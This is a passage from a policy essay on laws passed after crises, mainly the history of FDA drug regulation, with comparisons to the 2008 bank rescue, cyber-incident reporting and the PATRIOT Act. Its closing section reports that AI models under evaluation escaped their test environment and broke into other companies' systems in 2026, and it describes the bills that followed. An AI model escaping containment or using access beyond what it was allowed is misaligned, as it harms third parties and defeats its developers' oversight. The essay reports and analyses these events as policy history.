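The section on fines shows how Congress combined the two Senate bills. A company can owe up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per case, as Enzi and Kennedy had proposed. If it ignores a written notice, the fine doubles every 30 days, as in Grassley and Dodd's bill, though with different upper limits.

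Grassley and Dodd had less success in changing the FDA's structure. Grassley offered an amendment to strengthen the safety office's authority over approved drugs, and the Senate narrowly rejected it. Congress accepted the explanation that the FDA had lacked legal powers, but largely set aside Graham's argument that the wrong people would be using them.

Congress also weakened the proposed limits on advertising. Enzi and Kennedy's bill would have let the FDA ban consumer advertising of a new drug for up to two years. The act instead offered companies a voluntary review of their television advertisements, which would start only if companies paid at least $11.25 million in fees within 120 days.

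### An event and a date

Copeland in 1937 and Kefauver in 1962 both had bills under way when a disaster helped them, but neither could have known when it would come. The senators who wanted a drug safety law after Vioxx knew more than two years ahead when Congress would have to pass an FDA bill. They had time to hold hearings, compare drafts and wait for expert advice without losing their chance to pass a law.

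The 2007 deadline for renewing the fees would probably not have been enough on its own. Congress had also renewed them in 1997 and 2002, and both times it did little about the safety of drugs already on sale beyond letting the FDA spend some of the money on it. Vioxx, together with evidence in 2004 that some antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts in children, gave legislators a reason to ask for more in 2007. In the two-stage model of coupling, the withdrawal opened an agenda window and the expiring fees opened a decision window. This is only one case, though, and the change of party control may also have helped.

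Using a bill that had to pass also limited what supporters of a separate centre could demand, because few members would have risked the FDA's funding to save a provision that others strongly opposed. The deadline attracted unrelated proposals too. The Senate's bill included sections on food safety, which negotiators kept, and on importing prescription drugs and selling pet turtles, which they dropped. The act renewed the fees only until 1 October 2012, so anyone whose proposal had failed knew when Congress would next have to take up the subject.

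## What happens to a law passed in a crisis once attention fades?

After Congress passes a law in a crisis, most people stop following the subject, but the companies it regulates deal with the law every working day. Lloyd Cutler bargained over the 1962 drug law for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association. Senator Kefauver, the law's sponsor, died in 1963, but Cutler filed a brief for the same association in 1973, when the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much power the law gave the FDA.

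The contest over a law continues during implementation, but fewer people take part. Officials write rules that define the statute's general terms precisely, and they need money and staff to apply them. Companies ask for more time, lobby over budgets and sue. A company that lost in Congress can still win at any of these stages, and few voters will notice.

### Early rules under the 1938 act

The 1938 act required companies to test new drugs for safety by "all methods reasonably applicable", but didn't specify them. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how little the FDA could demand at first. When its scientists published advice on trial methods in 1944, they had to add that it was "not a regulation". In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that a company would hand samples to a local doctor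 and later submit his letter saying that eight patients had done well.

The agency still used the act to keep some worthless cancer and diabetes remedies off the market by treating them as unsafe. But its staff was small for its workload. Between 1938 and 1962 it allowed 9,457 applications to take effect, nearly 400 a year, while its enforcement agents numbered only in the low hundreds.

*Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) describes how companies also turned one of the early rules to their advantage. The 1938 act did not create a class of prescription-only medicines, so the FDA created one by regulation. A company that restricted a drug to prescription sale could leave detailed directions off the label. Companies then restricted nearly all their products, which protected them from charges of misleading labelling but made it harder for doctors to tell which drugs were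 especially dangerous.

In 1951, Congress required prescriptions for dangerous drugs. Drug companies and doctors opposed letting the FDA decide which drugs were dangerous, and Congress took that power away from the agency.

### The 1963 rules on drug trials

The FDA had held authority over experimental drugs since 1938 but had barely used it. Its first rules required little more than a signed statement from the researcher that he had adequate facilities and would supervise the drug's use. On 10 August 1962, less than four weeks after the thalidomide story broke, the agency proposed much stricter rules under the 1938 act, before Congress had passed the new one.

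The final rules came out in January 1963. Before giving a new drug to people, a company had to send the FDA the results of animal tests, details of how it made the drug and a plan for the first trial. Researchers had to sign commitments to supervise their trials personally, tell patients that the drug was experimental and report harmful effects. The rules also divided testing into phases, which companies still use:

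- **Phase 1:** the first tests on people, usually 20 to 80 of them, to study side effects at different doses.
- **Phase 2:** controlled trials to see whether the drug works, usually with no more than a few hundred patients.
- **Phase 3:** larger trials, with several hundred to several thousand patients, to weigh benefits against risks.

The rules did not tell companies what would count as a good trial. For several years, companies often learned that their evidence was inadequate only when the FDA refused their applications. Some officials chose not to help design trials because they thought doing so would keep them from judging those trials neutrally.

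### Who reviewed the older drugs?

Makers of drugs that the FDA had already cleared for safety had until October 1964 to produce evidence that the drugs worked. That year the FDA ordered companies to report on these products, but the companies did not comply, and their association challenged the order in court. Almost six years later, the court had still not decided the case.

The review began only after James Goddard became head of the FDA in 1966 and asked the National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, to carry it out. The Academy divided 180 specialists into 30 panels, according to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*. The panels judged each claim for a drug separately, using evidence from the company, the FDA's files, medical journals and their own knowledge. They delivered the last of their 2,824 reports in April 1969.

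The panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs had enough evidence for every use their makers claimed. But the panels could rate a claim "probably" or "possibly" effective, so a claim that lacked substantial evidence was not necessarily false.

The results look better when counted by drug. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures the FDA gave Congress, which show that the review covered about 3,400 products. Other sources give totals of up to 4,000. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the 3,400, or roughly two-thirds, effective for at least one use. Many companies had evidently taken a drug that worked for one illness and advertised it for several others.

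For every drug the FDA had cleared, about five identical or similar products were also on sale, many of which the agency had never reviewed. In January 1968 the FDA announced that it would apply the panels' findings to these products too.

### How the FDA removed ineffective drugs

The act gave a company the opportunity for a hearing before the FDA withdrew its drug. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, the Supreme Court estimated that separate hearings could have meant 1,000 to 3,500 proceedings, each probably lasting weeks. The FDA's first attempts to avoid these hearings failed when courts blocked its action against several products, including Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn.

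Herbert Ley, who followed Goddard as head of the FDA, supported a different approach. In 1969 and 1970, the agency issued rules defining the "adequate and well-controlled" investigations that the 1962 act required. A company would get a hearing only if it first pointed to such evidence. Letters from satisfied doctors did not count, and an uncontrolled study was not enough on its own.

Few studies from before 1962 could meet this standard. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of them "inadequate beyond belief". By the end of 1971 the agency had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and found that none justified a hearing.

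The wording behind these rules came from a late compromise over the 1962 bill. The industry does not seem to have understood its importance when it agreed, but a government lawyer remarked at the time that the language gave the department "all kinds of power", especially the word "adequate". Two adjectives in the statute mattered more to the drug industry than many of the provisions debated at length in the hearings, but only because officials were still working out their meaning seven years later.

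### Lawsuits from both sides

Drug companies sued to stop the FDA from withdrawing their products. The American Public Health Association, which represents health professionals, sued because the agency was withdrawing them too slowly.

The FDA had delayed in several ways. It kept each panel's report secret until it had finished its own evaluation. It gave companies another 12 months to find better evidence for drugs it rated "probably effective", and six months for those it rated "possibly effective". It left some drugs on sale even after the company had missed the deadline for requesting a hearing. In September 1970 the agency's head told the court he expected to publish every report by July 1971, but in February 1972 the FDA admitted it had not yet evaluated 814 of them.

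Judge William Bryant ruled against the FDA in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). He wrote that Congress had already given companies two years to prepare, and that the FDA had no right to extend that period far beyond what the act allowed. He concluded that the agency should release the remaining reports at once and that the court should set a deadline for finishing the review.

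The Supreme Court settled the companies' main objections in June 1973, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* and three related cases. It held that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company that lacked suitable evidence. It also held that the agency could itself decide, subject to court review, whether a product was a "new drug" that needed approval, and could apply one decision to a group of similar products. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that "only paralysis would result" if the government had to fight every case separately.

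Hynson lost on these principles but won a hearing for its drug Lutrexin, which it sold for problems in pregnancy. A majority of the justices thought the company's evidence was good enough to justify one.

Until these decisions, nobody knew for sure whether the FDA could enforce the efficacy rule against thousands of existing products. By then, more than ten years had passed since President Kennedy promised that any drug on the market would be safe and effective. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations from the market.

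### The last cases

The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open. A company with a weak product therefore had good reason to request a hearing and wait. In 1984 an estimated 1,800 products under review were still on sale without approval, according to Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*.

One of the longest cases involved pills that combined two kinds of hormone to treat menopause symptoms. Syntho Pharmaceuticals requested a hearing in 2003. The FDA wrote in 2011 and again in June 2025 to ask whether the company still wanted one, and Syntho withdrew its request that August. The agency announced its final decision against the pills in May 2026. By late August, it had twice postponed the date the decision would take effect.

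Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen Androgen Fixed Combination* (2026), by a former FDA official, reports that during the delay two firms could sell the pills, but the agency would not accept applications from others that wanted to copy them. The slow procedure let ineffective products stay on sale and protected their makers from competition.

FDA finished most of its drug efficacy review long ago, so unfinished cases are unusual. But its status page, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, still lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. The makers of the drugs in these proceedings have not had to meet a deadline that Congress set for 1964.

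### Nachlis on control after approval

Nachlis, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that the FDA's strength in approving drugs hid a "pocket of weakness" after approval. He studied attempts to control sedatives, stimulants and tranquillisers between 1938 and 1982. About a fifth of American adults took one of these drugs in most years. Doctors and officials worried for decades about addiction and overuse, yet Valium was the Western world's most prescribed medicine from 1968 to 1981.

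According to Nachlis, every available response had a serious drawback. The FDA could change a drug's label or advertising, but this only informed doctors, who could still prescribe as they liked. Moving a drug into a stricter legal category required strong evidence and could mean a long fight with its maker. Taking a drug off the market would deprive many patients of a useful treatment and suggest that the agency had been wrong to approve it.

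Congress was also reluctant to act. A 1947 bill would have put barbiturates under the law on illegal narcotics. Doctors, pharmacists and drug companies opposed it, and so did the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which did not want to police ordinary patients and their doctors.

Nachlis traces the weakness partly to the disasters. Each scare led reformers to strengthen the checks before approval, because officials feared blame for letting a dangerous drug onto the market. Companies accepted an expensive approval process and gained wide freedom once their drugs were approved. If he is right, laws passed after disasters can leave a regulator weak in areas the disaster did not draw attention to.

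Nachlis's cases are difficult for any regulator, because millions of people wanted these drugs and many benefited from them. The review of older medicines shows that the FDA could act against approved drugs when the law made companies supply the evidence. But that review covered only whether a drug worked, and Valium did. His account seems right for effective drugs with serious risks, and it fits what happened with Vioxx more than twenty years after his study ends.

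### How the 2007 act has worked

The 2007 act required the FDA to conduct an annual review of the studies that companies still owed when the act passed. In *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the FDA counted 1,636 of these studies, of which only 34 were still open in late 2024.

This is progress, though closing a study does not always mean a company finished it. The FDA's main drug centre, which handled 1,553 of the studies, accepted 1,119 as complete and released companies from another 406. It can do this if a study is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful. Companies were not responsible for the whole backlog, because at the first annual review they had already submitted final reports for 565 studies that the FDA still listed as open.

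The record on newer studies is mixed. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, reports that 70% of the required studies open in the 2024 fiscal year were on schedule. Of the 316 studies the FDA required in 2018, companies had completed 35% and fallen behind on 24%. They had completed 69% of the studies they agreed to voluntarily that year. That comparison may understate how well the legal requirement works, because companies can volunteer for easier studies, and the required ones include trials in children, which often start late.

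In 2015 the Government Accountability Office found that the FDA's data on these studies were incomplete, out of date and sometimes wrong, so the agency could not use them for systematic oversight. This kept it from making full use of its new powers to order studies and fine companies.

The risk management plans that the act introduced may, for example, require special training for doctors or limit which pharmacies can supply a drug. In 2013 the health department's inspector general examined companies' assessments of 49 plans. Nearly half the assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the FDA judged that only seven plans had met all their goals. The inspector general also found that the FDA had no reliable way to tell whether the plans made patients safer.

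Congress was more specific about monitoring, telling the FDA to build a system that could analyse the health records of 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The agency met both targets with a pilot project and launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and health organisations keep the records on their own computers, run the FDA's queries on them and send back summaries.

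Sentinel lets the FDA investigate a risk without waiting for a company. In 2012, for instance, the agency used the system's pilot version to examine reports of bleeding in patients who took dabigatran, a new blood thinner. Bleeding did not appear to be more common than with warfarin, the older treatment. But insurance records can lack details such as whether a patient smokes or takes non-prescription painkillers, so the system cannot replace every trial.

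Congress could check whether the FDA had reached 100 million records by a certain date more easily than whether a risk plan had prevented injuries. This may be one reason Sentinel made steadier progress, although building a database is also simpler than changing how doctors treat patients.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened, once attention faded, to laws that benefited the public broadly at the expense of organised interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but Congress gradually added new breaks. In 2002, Congress largely reversed a 1996 law meant to reduce farm subsidies.

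Airline deregulation lasted much better. After the 1978 law, Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, and older ones spent heavily to reorganise their routes around large hubs. Few could easily return to the old system. Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one.

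His argument fits the 1962 act well, although drug regulation was not among his main cases. Companies hired people who could run controlled trials, and researchers founded a professional society for such trials in 1978. A firm that had paid for good trials had a reason to support a rule that kept untested competitors off the market. By contrast, a company has little to gain from finishing a safety study of a drug it already sells, because the results may reduce sales.

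A burden of proof on the seller has been so durable partly because a maker that can't sell its product until it supplies evidence loses money by delaying. The burden can fail when the product stays on sale during the dispute, because the maker then earns money from the delay. The 1962 act put the same burden on the makers of new and old drugs, but the makers of old drugs could keep selling while they argued.

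Deadlines needed someone willing to enforce them. The FDA let the 1964 deadline for older drugs pass, and a court intervened only because the American Public Health Association had the money, lawyers and patience to sue. Such organisations are a reform's constituency, the people who will defend it after the public has lost interest. Families harmed by a drug may campaign hard for a law, but a professional association is more likely to be there ten years later to complain about a missed deadline.

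A separate source of money also protects a law from annual budget arguments. The current authorisation for the fees that drug companies pay the FDA ends in September 2027, and the agency published its proposals for the next agreement in August 2026, as Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*. The drawback is that the agency first negotiates its goals with the industry that pays the fees.

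## Does having a bill ready produce a better law?

Congress had a detailed bill before the elixir deaths and before the thalidomide story, but not before the tetanus deaths of 1901 or the withdrawal of Vioxx. The table compares what legislators already had, what they added and what they gave up.

| Law | Text before the event | Main text added afterwards | Text dropped before passage | Months to signature |
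|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902, biologics | No American bill, but European laws to copy | The whole bill: licences, inspection, expiry dates | Ban on using expired products | 8 |
| 1938, food and drugs | A bill under revision since 1933 | Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | FDA control of advertising | 8 |
| 1962, efficacy | Kefauver's 1961 bill and the health department's drafts | Animal tests, patients' consent, a definition of "substantial evidence" | Compulsory licensing of patents; federal licences for drug makers | 3 |
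| 2007, approved drugs | No bill, but an old proposal for an independent safety office | Power to order studies and label changes; fines | Separate safety centre; limits on advertising new drugs | 36 |

The months are counted from the first reports of deaths in St. Louis and in Tulsa, the *Washington Post* article on thalidomide, and Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx. The starting date matters most for the 1962 law, which took more than ten months if the count begins with thalidomide's withdrawal in West Germany in November 1961.

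Having a bill ready did not reliably make Congress act faster. The 1938 act took as long to pass after its focusing event as the 1902 act did, although its supporters had been redrafting it for more than four years. Industry opposition and the legislative calendar explain the timing better. In 1902 and 1962 much of the industry was willing to accept a law, and the 2007 act passed only when the FDA's authority to collect user fees came up for renewal.

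Provisions written after a disaster usually addressed the harm more closely than those drafted beforehand. The new-drug clause of 1938 and the label deadlines of 2007 both dealt with what had gone wrong, whereas the efficacy rule of 1962 came from an inquiry into drug prices.

Older drafts had an advantage because critics had already found some of their faults. By August 1962, officials had long known that Kefauver's efficacy rule needed a transition period. By contrast, the 1902 bill had no hearings, and officials soon ran into problems because it did not address whether a medicine worked.

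Being ready did not save a provision from organised opponents, who defeated FDA control of advertising in 1938 and compulsory licensing in 1962.

### The bank rescue of 2008

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what the government could do if the crisis got worse. Under their "break the glass" plan, the government could buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky home loans with a federal guarantee. They had in mind a fund of $500 billion.

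Every option needed approval from Congress, and Swagel (2009) writes that there was "no prospect" of getting it while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked at the Treasury at the time, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also feared a refusal could set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. The officials did not take the plan to Congress that spring.

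Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. One section would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury Secretary's decisions, which caused an uproar. Congress kept the $700 billion but added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executives' pay. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. The House passed an amended version on 3 October.

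Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had preferred buying assets since the spring, but some of his staff had doubts and wanted the law to give them more choice. The final act let the Treasury buy any financial instrument if, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, it judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Ten days after the vote, the Treasury offered to buy shares in banks instead. Jester and colleagues explain that the eligible assets included more than 20,000 different mortgage securities and the Treasury probably could not have held even test auctions before December.

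The Treasury eventually paid out $444 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2024). About $205 billion went to the main programme for buying bank shares. Only $19 billion, or 4%, went into investment partnerships meant to revive the market for securities backed by loans.

The Treasury wrote a memo in April and a three-page bill in September, and it soon set aside the plan in the bill. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's essay on preparing for AI crises, confuses the two documents when it says that the rescue's terms rested largely on a three-page proposal drafted months before the crisis. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* is more accurate when it says that the April plan "formed the bones" of the programme, since buying bank shares was one of the memo's options.

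The work done in the spring still helped, because officials had already compared the options and could switch to another within days. If Congress had passed a narrow bill for buying mortgage assets, the Treasury might have had to ask for new powers while banks were failing. The drawback of the broader wording was that the resulting programme differed from the one Congress had debated, and it later supported car makers as well.

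Waiting for a crisis also had a drawback. To get the law passed, Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had to tell Congress that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel thinks the way they proposed the rescue must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed, though he leaves open how much.

### Reporting cyberattacks

Supporters of a law on reporting cyberattacks had much longer to prepare. Senator Susan Collins sponsored an unsuccessful cybersecurity bill in 2012, and in December 2015 Congress settled for voluntary reporting. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress had set up, made 80 recommendations for defending American networks (Defense One, 2020). It also offered legislative proposals, including one on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, such as fuel and power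 supplies, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*.

Nine months later, the public learned that Russian spies had broken into networks through software made by SolarWinds. The breach affected at least ten federal agencies and several hundred companies, according to Roll Call's *Congress seeks to compel infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks* (2021). In February 2021 Representative Bennie Thompson looked forward to "trying again this year" to pass a reporting law, as The Record reported. That May, an attack by criminals demanding a ransom shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol to the East Coast.

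Supporters still needed several attempts to pass the law. Senator Mark Warner's office (2021) announced a bipartisan bill in July. According to his office, Warner and other senators tried in November to add a reporting requirement to the annual defence bill, using text from a bill by Gary Peters and Rob Portman. That attempt failed, and Congress passed the law in March 2022, 15 months after the SolarWinds breach became public. A statement at a later congressional hearing credited both attacks with prompting the law.

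The Commission counted the law among its major wins in its follow-up report, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Solarium Commission releases report evaluating 2022 implementation progress for key proposals* (2024). It probably deserves part of the credit, because it gave legislators a proposal before the breach and one of its chairmen, Angus King, was a senator. But Collins had been working on the subject since 2012, and the text that senators put forward in November 2021 came from Peters and Portman.

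Congress left a federal agency to define which companies and incidents the law covered. The agency had still not published a final rule by 18 June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CIRCIA Rulemaking Keeps Federal Cyber Reporting In Motion* (2026), and critics called its draft broad and costly. The reporting duty had not taken effect more than four years after Congress passed the law.

### The PATRIOT Act

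The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. According to gabsherm, its core was a set of existing surveillance proposals that had lacked the political will to pass. The Justice Department had sought some of these powers for years, and Congress had refused several of them.

The House Judiciary Committee examined the bill and approved a more limited version by 36 votes to 0. House leaders then replaced it with text much closer to the Senate's, and the House passed that text on 12 October, before most members could have read it. The Senate approved the final act by 98 votes to 1.

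In Kingdon's account, specialists improve a proposal by arguing about it for years. Those arguments had taken place by 2001, but House leaders discarded the version of the bill that reflected them. Congress may also have had good reasons for its earlier refusals, so long-standing support for a proposal doesn't show that it would make a good law.

### Three crises compared

Chatham House, a British research institute, compared three international crises in a 2026 report. It concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and procedures.

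After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on tougher rules on how much capital banks must hold. They also made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic cooperation. Chatham House attributes this response to four conditions. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, capable institutions already existed, and central banks and finance ministries could act quickly.

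The second crisis was WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped its spread by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready.

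COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international institutions or procedures. Governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

Three cases chosen for their differences cannot show which condition matters most. The point about institutions fits the drug laws, since in both 1902 and 1938 Congress gave new powers to a body that already had trained scientists. The claim that experts understood the financial crisis is more doubtful. They may have known how losses spread from bank to bank, but they disagreed about what caused the losses and how to prevent more.

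### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks ready-made proposals contribute to bad laws. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she accepts Kingdon's account of policy windows but finds it alarming. During a financial crisis, legislators feel they must act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they choose "off-the-rack" proposals designed for a different problem. The laws are then hard to repeal because opponents can block any change at many points. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls this pattern an "Iron Law".

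One of Romano's examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. Congress took its rule on companies' internal financial controls from a 1991 banking law. According to Romano, nobody analysed whether the rule suited companies of every size, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest from part of it. She also criticises the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis. It ran to 848 pages and called for 400 new regulations, but did not deal with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government had rescued.

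Romano wants such laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Independent experts would first judge each law against criteria written into it. If the responsible committees did nothing, the experts' recommendation would go to a vote anyway.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) replies that reform rarely passes without a crisis. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, whereas banks have money and a common interest. Only a major crisis gives politicians enough reason to organise investors, and industry regains its influence afterwards. He calls the result a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which hesitant rules, weak enforcement and partial repeal follow a strong law. He thinks a crisis law's flaws usually get fixed later, and that an expiry date would give industry another chance to defeat the law after most people had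 stopped paying attention.

Romano answers that investors always have well-organised allies, including trade unions and public pension funds. She adds that Coffee cannot claim both that industry dominates the writing of rules and that this process corrects a law's mistakes. The objection is fair but not decisive, because an agency under industry pressure could both correct a law's mistakes and weaken its useful parts. Coffee (2018) later described American financial policy since 2012 as almost entirely deregulatory, which fits his prediction.

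Expiry dates have a mixed record. They can prompt a review of a law, but the review is of little use if the reviewers don't know how officials are applying it. Congress set some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, credits these dates with forcing a calmer second look. Congress made most of the powers permanent in 2006. It kept extending another, on business records, while few people outside government knew that officials were using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

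The FDA's user fees are a more encouraging example. Their expiry in 2007 led Congress to strengthen drug regulation, largely because drug companies also needed a bill to pass. If the regulation itself had been due to expire, the companies would have had an incentive to block its renewal.

### What the efficacy rule cost

Some economists think the 1962 drug law did great harm. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that 61% fewer new drugs reached the market after the law than would have without it. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, cite this estimate and call the law a bigger tragedy than thalidomide, because patients went without medicines that companies never finished developing. They also object that Kefauver's bill had "almost nothing to do with" thalidomide.

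The 61% figure depends on Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the law, and the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Their comparison suggests that the American law reduced innovation, but that much of the fall had other causes.

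The quality of the missing drugs matters as much as their number. Hooper and Henderson suggest that patients may have about 60% fewer good new drugs. But when the FDA reviewed older medicines, it found about a third of them ineffective for every use their makers claimed, so some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless too. Peltzman thought the law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones, and compared its effect to "an arbitrary marketing quota".

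Some of Hooper and Henderson's other evidence is weaker. They report that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. Most of that increase came decades after the law, when companies were studying different diseases and running different trials. They also repeat a former colleague's claim that Frances Kelsey delayed thalidomide because she had lost part of the application. This is a second-hand recollection, and it does not explain why she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

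An expiry date would not easily have settled the argument over the 1962 law. Under a six-year limit, Congress would have had to renew the law by October 1968, before the panels had finished reviewing older drugs and about five years before Peltzman published his estimate. It would have voted without good evidence of the law's benefits or costs, while drug companies were still fighting the rule in court. Requiring a public study of the law's effects by a fixed date would have been less risky than an expiry date, though legislators could have ignored it.

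## Did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 open a window for AI testing law?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' computer systems. One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Within a week of the first disclosure, members of Congress had introduced three bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. None had become law by late November.

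The incident gave the bills publicity and their sponsors an argument. It had less effect on what the bills contained, because much of the text had already been written. The most serious talks in the Senate came in September, after a different event.

### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible and had broken in during an evaluation. One of the two models was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Reuters later reported that the models had also reached a customer of another firm, Modal.

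On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. By the autumn, legislators were reacting to a series of incidents, so it is hard to say how much the first one contributed.

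### What Congress already had

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in September 2025 to set up a programme in the Department of Energy that would assess and monitor advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system, or pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rule. This is close to premarket review, although the bill did not require systems to pass the programme's tests before deployment.

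The other main proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is stamped 2 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits by outside firms. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes these rules as state laws raised to a national standard. Like the drafters of the 1902 act, Obernolte and Trahan could copy from existing laws.

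In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating frontier developers for three years. This kind of federal override of state law is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, judged it the best federal proposal so far but wrote that Congress should not pass it in that form. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

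Kingdon's "softening up" was under way before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in. In early June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). On 25 June a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the bill would give it a basis in law.

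### Three bills in three days

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role. The bill would create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents and a federal framework for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or uses it widely. Warner almost certainly drafted the bill before that day. Its official purpose, to improve "the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents" involving AI, repeats the title of a bill he co-sponsored in 2024, though the testing framework may be newer.

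Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The government could order a shutdown or restriction, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill's stated purpose does not include testing or audits. Of the three bills, it looks most like a direct response to the incident, though Lieu and Moran may have started work on it before the incident.

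Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. They had taken the rules for frontier developers out of their June draft and made them a separate bill. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that this took seven weeks from draft to bill, which it describes as fast for Congress on any subject.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have mostly written it before the news about OpenAI, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is dated 21 July. One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, still made use of the news. She said in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents should not "stay behind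 closed doors".

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill sorts developers by size, and each group must also follow the rules for the groups above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
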